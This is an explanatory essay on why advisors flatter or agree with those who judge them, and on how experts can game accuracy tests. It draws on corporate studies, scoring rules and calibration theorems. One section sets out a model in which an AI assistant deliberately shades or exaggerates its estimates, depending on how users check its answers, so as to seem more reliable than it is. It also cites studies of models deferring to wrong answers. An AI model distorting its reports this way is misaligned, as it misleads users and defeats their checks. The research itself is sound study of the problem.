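Prendergast's worker conforms because the boss has no objective measure of the work. *Sunflower Management and Capital Budgeting* (Boot, Milbourn and Thakor, 2002) shows that conformity can persist even when some results eventually become known. The paper calls this sunflower management, because sunflowers turn towards the sun.

In their model, a vice president has an idea for a project and asks an analyst, who may or may not be talented, to investigate it. As in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, contradicting a confident boss makes an analyst look less able, so when the vice president judges the advice, she also judges the analyst. Analysts' pay depends on seeming talented, so they sometimes recommend projects that their own analysis shows to be bad. If the vice president is known to be pessimistic, analysts may advise against good projects instead.

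Feedback here depends on the decision, because the firm learns how a project turns out only if it accepts it. An analyst who helps a pessimistic boss reject a good project will therefore never be found out. An analyst who goes along with an optimistic boss may be exposed when the project fails, but by then the firm has spent the money. Boot and colleagues use this to explain why firms may invest too much even if their managers have no wish to expand the firm for its own sake.

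They also conclude that executives with very strong opinions about a project should decide on it without consulting an analyst. Suppose a project costs 60 and returns 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, so it is worth doing if the chance of success is above 60%. If analysts are as accurate as the advisors in the lockdown example, an honest recommendation to reject the project lowers a 70% chance of success to about 21%, and the vice president should cancel it. But if the vice president is initially 95% sure the project will succeed, the same recommendation lowers the chance only to about 68%. The project would go ahead anyway, so there is no point in paying for the analysis.

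This is reasonable if the executive's confidence is justified, but an overconfident executive will probably never discover the mistake. Conformity makes consultation even less worthwhile, because the executive knows that a report that agrees may contain no information. A ruler may therefore stop asking for advice partly because the advisors have become too agreeable.

Boot and colleagues also explain why firms can't easily remove the motive by paying every analyst the same. If an analyst's reputation rose above what the salary reflected, another employer would offer more, and the firm would have to match the offer or lose the analyst. If it fell below, the vice president would want to fire the analyst or cut the salary. The firm would therefore find it hard to keep a promise that pay won't depend on the boss's opinion, which is a problem for Prendergast's solution of giving up incentive pay.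 Permanent civil servants on fixed pay scales have some protection, but their promotions may still depend on a superior's opinion.

Career concerns don't always lead advisors to agree with the boss. In *Yes-Men and No-Men*, Kim and Ryu argue that if only the advisor knows how accurate his or her information is, the advisor may disobey instructions too often in order to look able.

### Do markets get rid of yes-men?

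Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, argues that yes-men are a problem of government. He says that a firm that relies on them loses money and tends to go bankrupt, whereas governments face little or no such pressure.

Block is right that governments lack an equivalent of profit and loss, which makes it harder for a ruler to discover bad advice. But bankruptcy can only get rid of yes-men if some rival firm manages without them. In Prendergast's model, every firm that can't measure its workers' output faces the same trade-off, and the best arrangement available to any of them may include some conformity. Competition would then hurt only the firms with more conformity than necessary.

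Evidence from large American companies suggests that agreeing with the boss can help a manager's career. For *The Other Pathway to the Boardroom* (2006), Westphal and Stern surveyed managers and chief executives at Forbes 500 companies to find out whether managers who ingratiated themselves with their chief executive were more likely to join the board of another company where the chief executive was a director. The main analysis covered 1,478 pairings of a board with a manager who did not yet sit on any board.

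In Westphal and Stern's study, managers were 64% more likely to get a board seat than those with an average level of ingratiation if, over the previous year, they had challenged the chief executive's opinion on strategy one time fewer, complimented his insight two more times and done him one more personal favour. About 9% of the pairings led to an appointment, so a 64% increase on that average rate would raise the chance to about 15%. Ingratiation helped most when managers lacked a degree from an elite university.

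The measure seems fairly reliable, because managers and chief executives gave similar answers about the same behaviour. But it combines agreement with compliments and favours, so it doesn't show how much agreement achieves alone. The researchers accounted for friendship, experience and several other factors, but managers chose whether to flatter their boss, and those who did may have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

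It is also unclear whether ingratiation works by making people seem competent or merely likeable. Westphal and Stern cite reviews of earlier research, including one that combined 69 studies, which found a weaker effect on ratings of competence or performance than on ratings of likeability. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from simple flattery. Their later study, which covered 760 outside directors according to Stanford Social Innovation Review (2007), found that directors gained seats most efficiently by ingratiating themselves with colleagues who controlled appointments and avoiding any part in controlling management. Choosing directors this way undermines one of a board's main purposes, which is to check the chief executive.

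A laboratory experiment helps separate liking from judgements of competence. In *Ingratiation and Favoritism* (Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval, 2012), groups of three workers performed a task, and a manager decided which of them would receive the highest payment. The manager could see how well each worker had done and their opinions on art and public policy, which had nothing to do with the task. In one version, workers could change their stated opinions after learning the manager's.

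Most workers moved their stated opinions towards the manager's, and those who had performed badly moved further. To check whether workers simply liked to agree, the researchers ran another version in which chance decided the payments. Workers then conformed much less, so most of the conformity was strategic. Most managers paid the best performer, but a significant share favoured workers who agreed with them, particularly when workers could not fake their opinions.

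Robin and colleagues then tied the managers' own pay to the workers' output. Managers paid more attention to performance, but some still favoured agreement, and workers ingratiated themselves just as much as before. This counts against the idea that market pressure is enough to stop ingratiation. It also shows that some bosses reward agreement even when it is no sign of competence and they can see the quality of the work directly. Workers did change their opinions less when they were charged for it.

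### What flattery does to the boss

In *Set up for a Fall*, Park, Westphal and Stern (2011) surveyed 451 chief executives of American companies and more than 3,000 directors and senior managers who dealt with chief executives. On average, the directors and managers reported that in the past year they had slightly exaggerated when complimenting the chief executive's strategic insight 3.64 times, and had expressed agreement on strategy 3.31 times when they didn't completely agree.

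Chief executives who received more of this treatment rated their own judgement and leadership higher, compared with the ratings their colleagues gave them. When their companies did badly, those who had become overconfident were less likely to change strategy, and the poor results tended to continue. At companies that were performing poorly, an increase of one standard deviation in flattery and insincere agreement eventually made the chief executive 64% more likely to be dismissed. (It is a coincidence that this is the same figure as in the study of board seats.)

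The dismissals partly support Block's argument, since markets did eventually punish chief executives who had too many flatterers. But the punishment took years and fell mainly on the executives. Many of the flatterers worked elsewhere, so they would not have suffered if the executive's company did badly.

Like most surveys, the study is limited because flattery wasn't assigned at random. Park and colleagues allowed for earlier performance, press coverage and other possible causes, and checked that flattered chief executives weren't simply those whom colleagues considered less able. The study also tests Prendergast's theory only indirectly. For most chief executives, subordinates were a small share of the possible flatterers, and leaving them out barely changed the results. The other possible flatterers were mainly directors and managers of other companies, whose pay the chief executive didn't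 set.

One finding doesn't fit the models well. Chief executives who received more flattery heard just as much bad news from their colleagues about performance, competitors and the progress of their strategy as those who received less. In Prendergast's model, conformity harms the boss by removing information from reports. These chief executives seem to have received the information but been too sure of themselves to act on it.

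Flatterers may also be hard to spot. According to Mays's *Corporate Sweet Talk*, another study by Stern and Westphal found that flattery wins board seats only if the target doesn't recognize the motive. The University Record describes later research in which people seeking influence came to like and admire a powerful colleague more just before meeting with that colleague. The colleagues found them likeable and apparently never suspected them of insincerity. If flatterers can bring themselves to believe what they say, a ruler who tries to judge their sincerity will learn little about whether they are right.

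## When only surprising advice is checked

Rulers who can't judge their advisors' sincerity can still check some of what the advisors report. Checking takes time, so they must choose what to check, and people tend to look harder at news they dislike. According to Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez showed this in 1992 with a fake medical test. Participants put saliva on a strip that supposedly detected a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Ditto and Lopez told some of them that green was a sign of the deficiency, and told the rest that green meant they were healthy. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Those hoping for green waited much longer before they accepted the result.

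Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002), in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, measured the habit with a logic puzzle. A questionnaire classed 44 Cornell students as having either strong, changeable emotions or weak, stable ones. The students then read a hypothesis that everyone of one type in a study had died early. They saw four cards, each representing a person from the study, with the person's type on one side and whether they died early or late on the other. To test the hypothesis, the students had to turn over two cards. Most people overlook the card showing a late death, which would refute the hypothesis if that person was of the supposedly doomed type. Of the 24 students whose own type was supposedly doomed, 11 (46%) chose the right cards, compared with 2 of the other 20 (10%).

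Dawson and colleagues suggest that people ask "Can I believe this?" about welcome claims and "Must I believe this?" about unwelcome ones. In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) similarly found that people disputed opposing arguments on gun control and affirmative action but accepted supporting ones uncritically.

The threatened students reasoned better than the others, so extra scrutiny is not harmful in itself. The trouble starts when advisors know which reports will escape it. (The later section on Iraq's weapons returns to this, because officials there questioned analysts repeatedly.)

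### An assistant that has to match its advertising

In *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, Cheng and Reshidi (2026) analyze how such checking affects an advisor's reports. Their advisor is an AI assistant whose company advertises how well it does in areas such as graduate-level mathematics. A user with a question about taxes or business doesn't know whether the assistant is equally reliable there, and the company wants it to look as if it is. The company gains nothing directly from agreement, whereas the usual explanations of AI sycophancy blame training that rewards agreement.

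Suppose a mayor asks an assistant how many cars cross the city's main bridge each day. The mayor expects about 50,000, with a standard deviation of 10,000, and the assistant knows this. Its own evidence points to 70,000. The best estimate is a weighted average of the two numbers, and the assistant's *precision* is the weight its evidence deserves. If the advertised precision is 0.97 and that figure is accurate, the assistant would answer 69,400. If its actual precision on traffic is only 0.3, the honest answer is 56,000.

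The true figure is normally distributed around the prior μ with variance 1/τ₀, and the assistant receives a signal s, which is the true figure plus normally distributed noise with variance 1/τ. Its precision is β = τ/(τ₀ + τ), and its honest answer is μ + β(s − μ). An assistant as good as advertised always answers honestly. For a weaker one, the company chooses a rule that turns honest estimates into answers and announces it to the mayor in advance. The mayor doesn't know which assistant is answering. After each answer, the mayor may check it and learn the true figure.

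The company wants to keep the mayor's odds that the assistant is as good as advertised as high as possible, and three things lower them on average:

- *The answers themselves.* An honest assistant with a precision of 0.3 lands within 5,000 cars of the mayor's prior 64% of the time, against 39% for one with a precision of 0.97. Cautious answers therefore suggest a weak assistant.
- *Checks on honest answers.* The weaker assistant's honest answers typically miss by about 8,400 cars, against 1,700 for the advertised one. If a check reveals a miss of 8,400, the mayor's odds fall by a factor of about 15,000.
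- *Checks on distorted answers.* Moving an answer away from the honest estimate makes it miss by more on average, and the cost rises with the square of the distance moved.

Cheng and Reshidi write the total loss, measured in the logarithm of the odds, as

loss = D(Q‖P) + D₀ · E[α(|r|)] + E[α(|r|) · (r − t)²] / 2v.

t is the distance of the honest estimate from the prior, r is the distance of the answer the assistant gives, and α(|r|) is the chance that the mayor checks an answer that far from the prior. E is the average over many questions. D(Q‖P) measures how much the spread of the assistant's answers, Q, differs from the spread expected of the advertised assistant, P, and is zero if the two spreads are identical. D₀ is the average cost of a check on an honest answer, about 9.6 in the example, and v is the advertised assistant's average squared error.

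Honesty is never the company's best strategy, however the mayor checks. Answers further from the prior are more typical of the advertised assistant, and this advantage grows without limit. The average cost of checking an honest answer can't exceed D₀, so no pattern of checking can cancel the advantage for every answer.

### Checking every answer equally often

If the mayor checks every answer with the same probability, the company can't avoid checks by changing its answers. It then does best by *exaggeration*, which means reporting something farther from the principal's view than the advisor's own evidence warrants. The best rule multiplies every honest estimate's distance from the prior by the same factor k, which is always above 1 and solves

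1/k − (β_L/β_H)k = aβ_L(k − 1)/(1 − β_H),

where β_L is the actual precision, β_H the advertised one and a the chance of a check.

Without checks, k is about 1.8 in the example, so the assistant turns its honest estimate of 56,000 into 60,800. If the mayor checks a quarter of all answers, k falls to about 1.19 and the answer falls to 57,100. Even if the mayor checks every answer, the assistant reports about 56,400. A very small exaggeration always helps the assistant, because it makes the assistant's answers look more like the advertised ones and adds almost nothing to the errors that checks reveal.

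This seems to contradict Gentzkow and Shapiro's result that agreement looks like competence. The results differ because the ruler asks for a different kind of answer. When an advisor can say only that a lockdown is necessary or unnecessary, a weaker advisor contradicts a confident ruler more often because he makes more mistakes. But suppose the ruler in that example, whose prior was 70%, asked for a probability instead. A high-quality advisor, who sees the truth, would say 0% or 100%. An honest normal advisor would say about 90% or 37%, depending on the signal. The better advisor now gives the bolder answers, although the question and the evidence are the same.

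Traffic estimates work the same way. If the mayor initially gives the assistant an even chance of being as good as advertised, an honest answer within 5,000 cars of the prior lowers that chance to about 38%. An answer farther away raises it to about 63%.

### When experts play safe

But numerical estimates don't always encourage boldness. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) study experts who want to seem well informed to an evaluator who later learns the truth. Experts who don't know how able they are tend to shift their reports towards what everyone expects, because an extreme prediction makes them look poorly informed.

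Suppose a traffic engineer's evidence points to 70,000 cars, and the evaluator assumes the engineer will report exactly what the evidence shows. The engineer shares the general expectation of 50,000 and so thinks the truth probably lies in between. A report of 60,000 is therefore likely to be closer to the truth than a report of 70,000, which would make the engineer's evidence seem more accurate than it was.

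The incentive reverses if the engineer knows how good the evidence is and the evaluator expects a best estimate that already allows for the prior. An estimate far from 50,000 then suggests evidence strong enough to outweigh the prior, so the engineer gains by exaggerating. Cheng and Reshidi's company is in this position. But Ottaviani and Sørensen find that if the evaluator still expects the raw evidence, even experts who know their ability remain conservative, though in some cases abler experts are less so.

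An expert faces these temptations when the evaluator believes what they say. An evaluator who understands the temptations can correct for any consistent bias but still loses detail. For example, the engineer may be able to credibly report only whether the figure is above or below 50,000.

In a laboratory experiment reported in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani found that people reported more truthfully when the state of the world was more uncertain and when evaluators assumed that reports were truthful. Both findings fit the theory, although some behaviour in the experiment did not.

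### Checking the surprises

Now suppose the mayor checks surprising answers more often than unsurprising ones. Every check is bad for a weak assistant on average, even when it has been honest, so answers close to the mayor's prior become safer. The company still wants its answers to resemble those of the advertised assistant, but it also has to consider how likely the mayor is to check each one. Its new target is the advertised spread of answers, with each answer weighted by

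exp(−D₀ · α(|r|)).

In the example, an answer that the mayor checks a quarter of the time gets about 9% of the weight of an answer the mayor never checks. If this difference in weight gives the target more answers near the prior than honest reporting would produce, every optimal rule puts some answers closer to the prior than the assistant's own best estimate. Cheng and Reshidi call this sycophancy.

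Cheng and Reshidi compute the best rule for precisions of 0.3 and 0.97 and one particular pattern of checking. In the bridge example, the mayor never checks an answer of exactly 50,000, checks about 8% of answers that are 2,000 cars away and 23% of those 5,000 away, and never checks more than 25%. The company then shades estimates within about 7,700 cars of the mayor's prior towards it, which covers about 85% of the assistant's estimates. It exaggerates the rest, because the chance of a check has levelled off at that distance and a bolder answer adds little risk. The company now lowers an honest estimate of 56,000, which it would raise to 57,100 if the mayor checked answers at a constant 25% rate.

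Even slightly uneven checking by the mayor can cause this. With the same two precisions, some sycophancy appears when the mayor checks 93% of answers that match the prior and every answer that clearly differs from it, as long as the checking rate rises steeply enough in between.

Higher advertised precision makes the problem worse. When it is close to 1, the company mainly wants to minimize the chance of a check multiplied by the average squared error that a check would reveal. Suppose the mayor checks 20% of answers that match the prior, and the chance of a check rises by one percentage point for every 1,000 cars by which an answer differs from the prior. An honest answer of 56,000 has a 26% chance of a check and an average squared error of 70 million, so the product is 18.2 million. An answer of 54,500 has a 24.5% chance and an average squared error of about 72 million, which lowers the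 product to 17.7 million, so the company does better by shading its answer toward the prior. If the mayor never checked an answer of 50,000 but might check any other, the company's best answer would approach 50,000 regardless of the evidence.

Cheng and Reshidi conclude that this incentive would remain even if training stopped rewarding agreement. If all answers were checked equally, the assistant would exaggerate instead. In the example, though, it would exaggerate by only about 400 cars, which would do the mayor little harm.

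### Who knows the rule, and who decides what to check

The company in the model publicly commits to a rule. Cheng and Reshidi argue that this suits AI, because a company sets an assistant's behaviour in training and can't consider each query as it arrives. This is a good reason to assume commitment, but not to assume that users know the rule, since few could say how much their assistant tones down or exaggerates its estimates. Commitment is also a less natural assumption for a human advisor, who can decide what to say each time.

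The best answer depends heavily on what the user knows. Suppose the mayor took every answer to be honest. With a constant 25% chance of a check, the same formulas give a best answer of about 58,400 instead of 57,100. With the uneven pattern of checking that produced the 85% figure, the assistant would do best to repeat the mayor's own 50,000 whenever its honest estimate was within about 12,000 cars of it, or about 97% of the time. In the original model, the company is restrained because a mayor who knew the rule would realize that such perfect agreement usually came from a weak assistant.

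The model also assumes that the mayor checks only surprising answers. A mayor who only wanted an accurate figure would have more reason to check unsurprising ones, because if assistants are honest, a surprising answer probably comes from a good assistant and leaves less doubt. If the mayor initially thinks the assistant is as likely to be good as not, the mayor's remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of about 6,800 cars after an answer of 50,000 but only 3,300 after an answer of 65,000.

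Cheng and Reshidi show that it is rational to check surprising answers more often if, as answers become more surprising, the stakes rise faster than the doubt falls. An answer of 65,000 might lead the mayor to build a second bridge, while 50,000 would mean doing nothing. Officials who are blamed for mistakes only when they depart from the status quo have a similar reason to check surprising advice. But this argument assumes honest answers. Once an assistant shades most of its answers towards the mayor's prior, the mayor may have good reason to check the agreeable ones more, which would weaken the incentive to shade. The model doesn't cover the effects of this change in checking.

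The experiments on scrutiny only partly support the model's assumption that the mayor looks harder at anything unexpected, including good news. They show that people look harder at conclusions they dislike. They also don't measure how often people check an AI assistant's answers against another source.

### Differences between topics

Cheng and Reshidi's model predicts how AI sycophancy varies by topic, a variation the usual explanations were not designed to explain. For a fixed advertised precision, sycophancy becomes rare on topics where the assistant is almost as good as advertised, because a check then reveals little. It also becomes rare where the assistant knows almost nothing, because its honest estimates would nearly all be close to the prior, and the company has to spread them out to make the assistant look competent. Sycophancy should therefore be most common somewhere in between.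 The gap between advertised and actual precision doesn't predict how common it is, because widening the gap through bolder advertising eventually makes sycophancy more common, while widening it by making the assistant weaker eventually makes it rarer.

Another prediction is that the assistant shades its answers more, on average, on topics where more uncertainty remains relative to the spread of honest answers, if the advertised precision is high enough and users check comparable surprises equally often. The ratio of remaining uncertainty to that spread is (1 − β_L)/β_L, which is about 2.3 when the actual precision is 0.3 and about 0.7 when it is 0.6.

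Cheng and Reshidi have no data of their own but cite two studies that found differences between topics. Çelebi and colleagues (2026) found that AI models adopted a self-declared expert's wrong answer more often in international law than in elementary mathematics. Ranaldi and Pucci (2025) found more sycophancy on questions of opinion than on ones with an objective answer.

The contrast between law and arithmetic fits the theory if AI models are nearly as good as advertised at arithmetic and less good at law. Other explanations fit equally well. For example, AI models may defer less on arithmetic because they are more confident in their answers. Questions of opinion are a poor test because the theory applies only when checking could reveal a true answer. A better test would keep the topic fixed and train assistants for users who check in different ways. If Cheng and Reshidi are right, an assistant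 trained for users who check at random should exaggerate, while one rewarded for agreement itself should keep agreeing.

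## Judging advisors by results

A ruler who checks only surprising reports encourages advisors to report what the ruler expects. The ruler could instead wait and compare every report with what happened, whether or not the ruler agreed with it. Goldman's eclipse example shows that this can sometimes be done without knowing the subject. An advisor whose standing depends on having been right gains nothing by agreeing with the ruler.

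The ruler still has to choose how to reward accuracy, and one obvious method encourages advisors to pretend to be certain. Suppose an advisor thinks there is an 80% chance of rain, and the ruler fines him one dollar for each percentage point between his forecast and the outcome, counting rain as 100% and no rain as 0%. An honest forecast costs him $20 if it rains and $80 if it doesn't, or $32 on average. A forecast of 100% costs him nothing if it rains and $100 if it doesn't, or $20 on average.

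Under a *proper scoring rule*, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting exactly what they believe. The best-known is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. The table shows the scores for an advisor who believes there is an 80% chance of rain.

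| Forecast of rain | Score if it rains | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.08 | 1.28 | 0.32 |
| 95% | 0.005 | 1.805 | 0.365 |
| 100% | 0 | 2 | 0.40 |

Barreras and Riascos (2019), in *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts*, give a short proof that honesty always wins. If a forecaster believes the probabilities f and reports g, the expected score is

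(1 − Σf²) + Σ(f − g)²,

where Σ means adding up over the possible outcomes. The quantity 1 − Σf² measures how uncertain the event is, and no report can change it. The quantity Σ(f − g)² measures how far the report is from the belief, and is zero only if the report is honest. The ruler's opinion doesn't appear in the formula at all.

The formula also shows why a ruler should compare advisors only on the same questions. An advisor who correctly gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads scores 0.5 on average, while a worse forecaster who says 90% for events that happen 99% of the time gets a better score, about 0.04.

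The ruler also needs to compare advisors on many questions. Suppose one advisor correctly gives an 80% chance to the likelier answer every time, while another knows nothing and always says 50%. On a single question, the ignorant advisor gets the better score 20% of the time. After ten questions, the ignorant advisor is still ahead 12% of the time, and after 50, less than 1% of the time.

Forecasting tournaments meet these conditions. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics over about two decades. On average, the experts did barely better than chance and worse than simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran a tournament in which teams gave probabilities for hundreds of world events, most of which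 would be settled within months. Tetlock helped lead the winning team, which recruited thousands of volunteers and named the top 2% "superforecasters". If they had only been lucky, most would have fallen back towards the average the next year, but as a group they kept their lead. The project also put them in teams together, which probably helped.

People can learn something about an advisor's accuracy even without formal scores. In the experiment in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, participants' use of advice had mostly settled by the end of the first third of each block of trials, which suggests they had worked out what the advisor was like. They still didn't give the advice its ideal weight.

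### Plans that usually work

A ruler's most important decisions seldom resemble tournament questions. When deciding whether to go to war, for example, a ruler may worry mainly about a small chance of a very bad result. In *Rational Sycophants and Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the game theorists Axelrod and Page show that rewarding advisors for good results in such cases can give them a reason to support harmful plans.

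Suppose a plan has a 90% chance of gaining a country $1 billion and a 10% chance of costing it $20 billion. On average it loses $1.1 billion, so the ruler should reject it. Now suppose that an advisor who supports the plan gains one point of standing if it succeeds and loses one if it fails. The advisor gains 0.8 points on average by supporting it (0.9 − 0.1). An advisor who opposes it gains nothing if the ruler drops the plan, because nobody finds out how it would have gone.

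Axelrod and Page call an advisor who responds to this incentive a *rational sycophant*. The advisor supports a plan that they expect to do harm on average, even though the ruler rewards good advice and punishes bad advice equally. This can happen whenever a plan's median outcome is positive but its average outcome is negative. With the stakes in the example, the ruler should reject the plan if the chance of failure is above 1 in 21, or about 4.8%, but the advisor gains by supporting it as long as the chance is below 50%.

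"Sycophant" is a slightly odd word for this, because the incentive doesn't depend on what the ruler thinks. The advisor would gain just as much by talking a reluctant ruler into the plan. The same incentive also discourages advisors from supporting good plans that usually look like a waste of money. If stockpiling medicines costs $1 billion nine times out of ten and saves $20 billion the tenth time, an advisor judged by results does best to oppose it.

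In principle, the ruler could punish failure 20 times as heavily as he rewards success. But in most governments, the worst an advisor risks is losing the job and some reputation, which may not be nearly 20 times as bad as success is good.

The ruler also learns very little when such a plan succeeds. Suppose careful advisors support only plans with a 1% chance of failure, rational sycophants support plans with a 10% chance, and the ruler thinks an advisor is equally likely to be either. A success is only 1.1 times as likely with a careful advisor as with a sycophant, so it raises the chance that the advisor is careful from 50% to about 52%. Ten successes in a row raise it to 72%, and it takes 31 to reach 95%. The ruler learns much more from a single failure, which lowers the chance from 50% to 9%, but by then the country has lost $20 billion.

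According to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Behind every overconfident leader might be a 'rational sycophant'* (2026), Axelrod and Page cite the Vietnam War, the Challenger space shuttle disaster and General Motors' decision to keep a faulty ignition switch. Axelrod also suspects that sycophancy contributed to Russian optimism about attacking Ukraine and American optimism about attacking Iran. The model shows that supporting such decisions could have been in the advisors' interests. It can't show that they saw the danger and kept quiet, and some of them may have underestimated it.

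### Judging the advice instead of the result

Axelrod and Page mainly recommend that leaders stop rewarding and punishing advisors for outcomes and judge them by the depth and coherence of their advice. This would remove the incentive to back plans that usually work, but it requires the ruler to assess arguments, which he can't do. He may mistake length for depth, or find an argument coherent mainly because it fits what he already believes.

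Axelrod and Page accept that their advice is hard to follow. According to the Ford School of Public Policy, this is because leaders can't help rewarding advice that turns out well. Axelrod and Page also suggest formal procedures that require leaders to consider worst-case scenarios, and a culture in which advisors are inclined to be honest.

A ruler needs less expertise to review worst cases. Anyone can see that a $20 billion loss would far outweigh a $1 billion gain, and advisors can't leave the disaster out of their reports. But the decision also depends on how likely the disaster is, and the ruler still needs the advisors to estimate that. An advisor can make the plan look worthwhile just by saying that the chance of disaster is 4% instead of 10%.

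The ruler could write down the advisor's 4% estimate and score it later. But if the true chance is 10%, an advisor who says 4% will get a better Brier score than an honest colleague nine times out of ten. The honest advisor still has the better score on average, but only slightly (0.180 versus 0.187, where lower is better). After 20 such plans, the dishonest advisor would still be ahead 39% of the time.

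Investors have the same problem with fund managers, even though they see results much more often. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) shows how a manager with no skill can copy a skilled manager's record. Suppose he has $100 million and wants to report a return about 10 percentage points higher than government bonds. He sells options, which here act as insurance against a fall in share prices. Buyers pay him $10 million, and he promises to pay them $110 million if prices fall below a certain level. If prices stay above that level, he keeps the $10 million and appears to have earned it by skill, but if they fall below it, the fund loses everything.

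At market prices, the chance of ruin is at most 1 in 11 each year, so the manager has at least a 62% chance of beating the bonds by 10% five years in a row, and a 39% chance of doing it for ten. In general, if he wants to multiply the ordinary return by x₁ in the first year, x₂ in the second and so on, he succeeds with a probability of at least 1/(x₁ × x₂ × …). Foster and Young point out that an honest manager who believes he can outsmart the market may take the same kind of risk, with the same result for investors.

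Foster and Young considered several reforms, including delaying bonuses, making managers invest their own money and fining them for poor results. None was enough to separate skilled managers from unskilled ones. The published version, *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* (2010), concludes that delaying bonuses or making managers pay them back won't stop managers from gaming their fees unless they also reveal their positions and strategies. Disclosure helps an investor who can recognize a dangerous portfolio. A ruler would have to understand the risks behind an advisor's successes to learn as much from them.

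### Passing a test without knowing anything

Rare disasters make a record hard to interpret, but even without them, a long record may fail to expose someone who knows nothing. A common test of weather forecasters is *calibration*. Forecasters are calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when they gave a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other figure they give. Someone who knows the true probabilities is practically certain to pass in the long run. In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that someone who knows nothing about the weather can pass too, whatever the weather does, by choosing some forecasts at random.

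Pomatto's *Calibration and Approachability* gives a simple version of their method. Suppose an ignorant forecaster, Bob, always puts the chance of rain at either 25% or 75%. To pass, he needs rain on no more than half of the days when he said 25%, and on at least half of the days when he said 75%. If his 75% forecasts have met this standard so far, he says 75%. If only his 25% forecasts have, he says 25%. If neither has, he chooses at random, favouring the forecast that has been less wrong.

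For example, suppose Bob says 75% when he puts the chance of rain above one half and 25% when he puts it below. It has rained on 16 of the 40 days for which he said 75%, which is 4 fewer than half, and on 36 of the 60 days for which he said 25%, which is 6 more than half. He now says 75% with probability 6/10 and 25% with probability 4/10. These odds balance the two errors, so neither rain nor a dry day is expected to make them worse overall. If he sets the odds this way each day, the errors grow much more slowly than the number of days, and shrink towards zero as a share of it. With a finer range of forecasts, Bob can be as closely calibrated as he likes.

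Bob's forecasts are useless, since they have nothing to do with the next day's weather. A real forecaster would get a better Brier score than Bob on the same days. But a ruler who looked only at calibration would think Bob was an expert.

Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that more sophisticated tests have the same weakness. Suppose Alice announces a test. Bob then gives her a theory that assigns a probability to every possible sequence of wet and dry days, and she passes or rejects it after a limited time. If an expert who knows the true probabilities, whatever they are, has at least a 95% chance of passing, then Bob can choose his theory at random in a way that brings his own chance as close to 95% as he likes, whatever the weather turns out to be.

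The proof treats the test as a game between Bob and Nature. Nature chooses the true probabilities, Bob chooses a theory, and Bob wins if he passes. If Bob knew what Nature had chosen, he could announce it and pass with a probability of 95%, like any true expert. The same holds if Nature chooses at random among several sets of probabilities, because their average is another set that Bob could announce. According to the minimax theorem, it doesn't matter which player commits to a strategy first in such a game, as long as both can randomize. Bob can therefore randomize in a way that does almost as well when he commits first and knows nothing about Nature's choice.

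In one of Pomatto's examples, the trick is easy to see. Alice watches the weather for ten days and passes Bob if his theory gave the actual sequence of wet and dry days a higher probability than a fair coin would. There are 1,024 possible sequences, so the coin gives each of them a probability of 1/1,024. Bob picks one sequence at random, declares it impossible and gives each of the others 1/1,023. He fails only if the sequence he ruled out occurs, so he passes with a probability of 99.9%. (Sandroni's theorem doesn't cover this particular test, because it would fail a true expert who knew that the weather really was like a fair coin.)

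Some tests with no time limit do better. For instance, Alice can use Bob's theory to find a number n for which the theory gives less than a 5% chance that the first n swans will be white and a black one will turn up later. She rejects the theory if this happens. A true expert fails less than 5% of the time, but however Bob randomizes, some run of white swans followed by a black one would get him rejected. But the black swan may take centuries to appear. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, prove that Alice cannot avoid such delays if she has to allow for every possible theory. Whatever test she uses, Bob can choose any period, however long, and randomize so that he is unlikely to be rejected within it.

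### How a tester can do better

These theorems assume that Alice judges one expert at a time and does not rule out any theory in advance, and that Bob can do any calculation he needs. She has a better chance if any of these assumptions is false.

The most practical change is to compare rival experts. If Alice knows that one of them is informed, a test by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein will probably identify that expert. If she doesn't know this, two ignorant experts may both pass a comparative test, even with unlimited data. Barreras and Riascos instead propose a contract that can work with a single event. Alice pays each expert the amount by which they beat the other's Brier score, plus a small bonus. An expert who does worse by more than the bonus has to pay her.

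An informed expert expects to make money from this contract, because nobody can beat an honest, informed forecast on average. An ignorant expert might think that the chance of rain could be either 20% or 80%. The safest forecast is then 50%, which loses by 0.18 on average to a rival who knows the truth. With a bonus of 0.1, the ignorant expert expects to lose 0.08 in the worst case and refuses the contract. (The bonus has to be small. The paper's own formula would set it at 0.36 here, and an ignorant expert could then say 50% and make a profit.)

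The contract relies on ignorant experts being extremely cautious. Barreras and Riascos assume that these experts consider only the worst case, but overconfident ones would sign the contract. It also fails if two ignorant experts make the same forecast, because neither beats the other and both collect the bonus. Two advisors who repeated the ruler's own opinion would therefore both get paid.

Alice can also rule out some theories in advance. If she knows that one of two theories is true, and the data will clearly distinguish them, Bob can only guess. With a test that passes true experts 95% of the time, he can guarantee himself only about a 52.5% chance of passing. Olszewski and Sandroni show that excluding theories that put the chances close to 50–50 too often can even be enough. But it doesn't help Alice to know only that the order of wet and dry days doesn't matter. A mixture of two such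 theories is another theory of the same kind, so the minimax argument still works and Bob is as safe as before. Alice also has to know something about the subject already, because if she excludes the true theory, she will reject a real expert.

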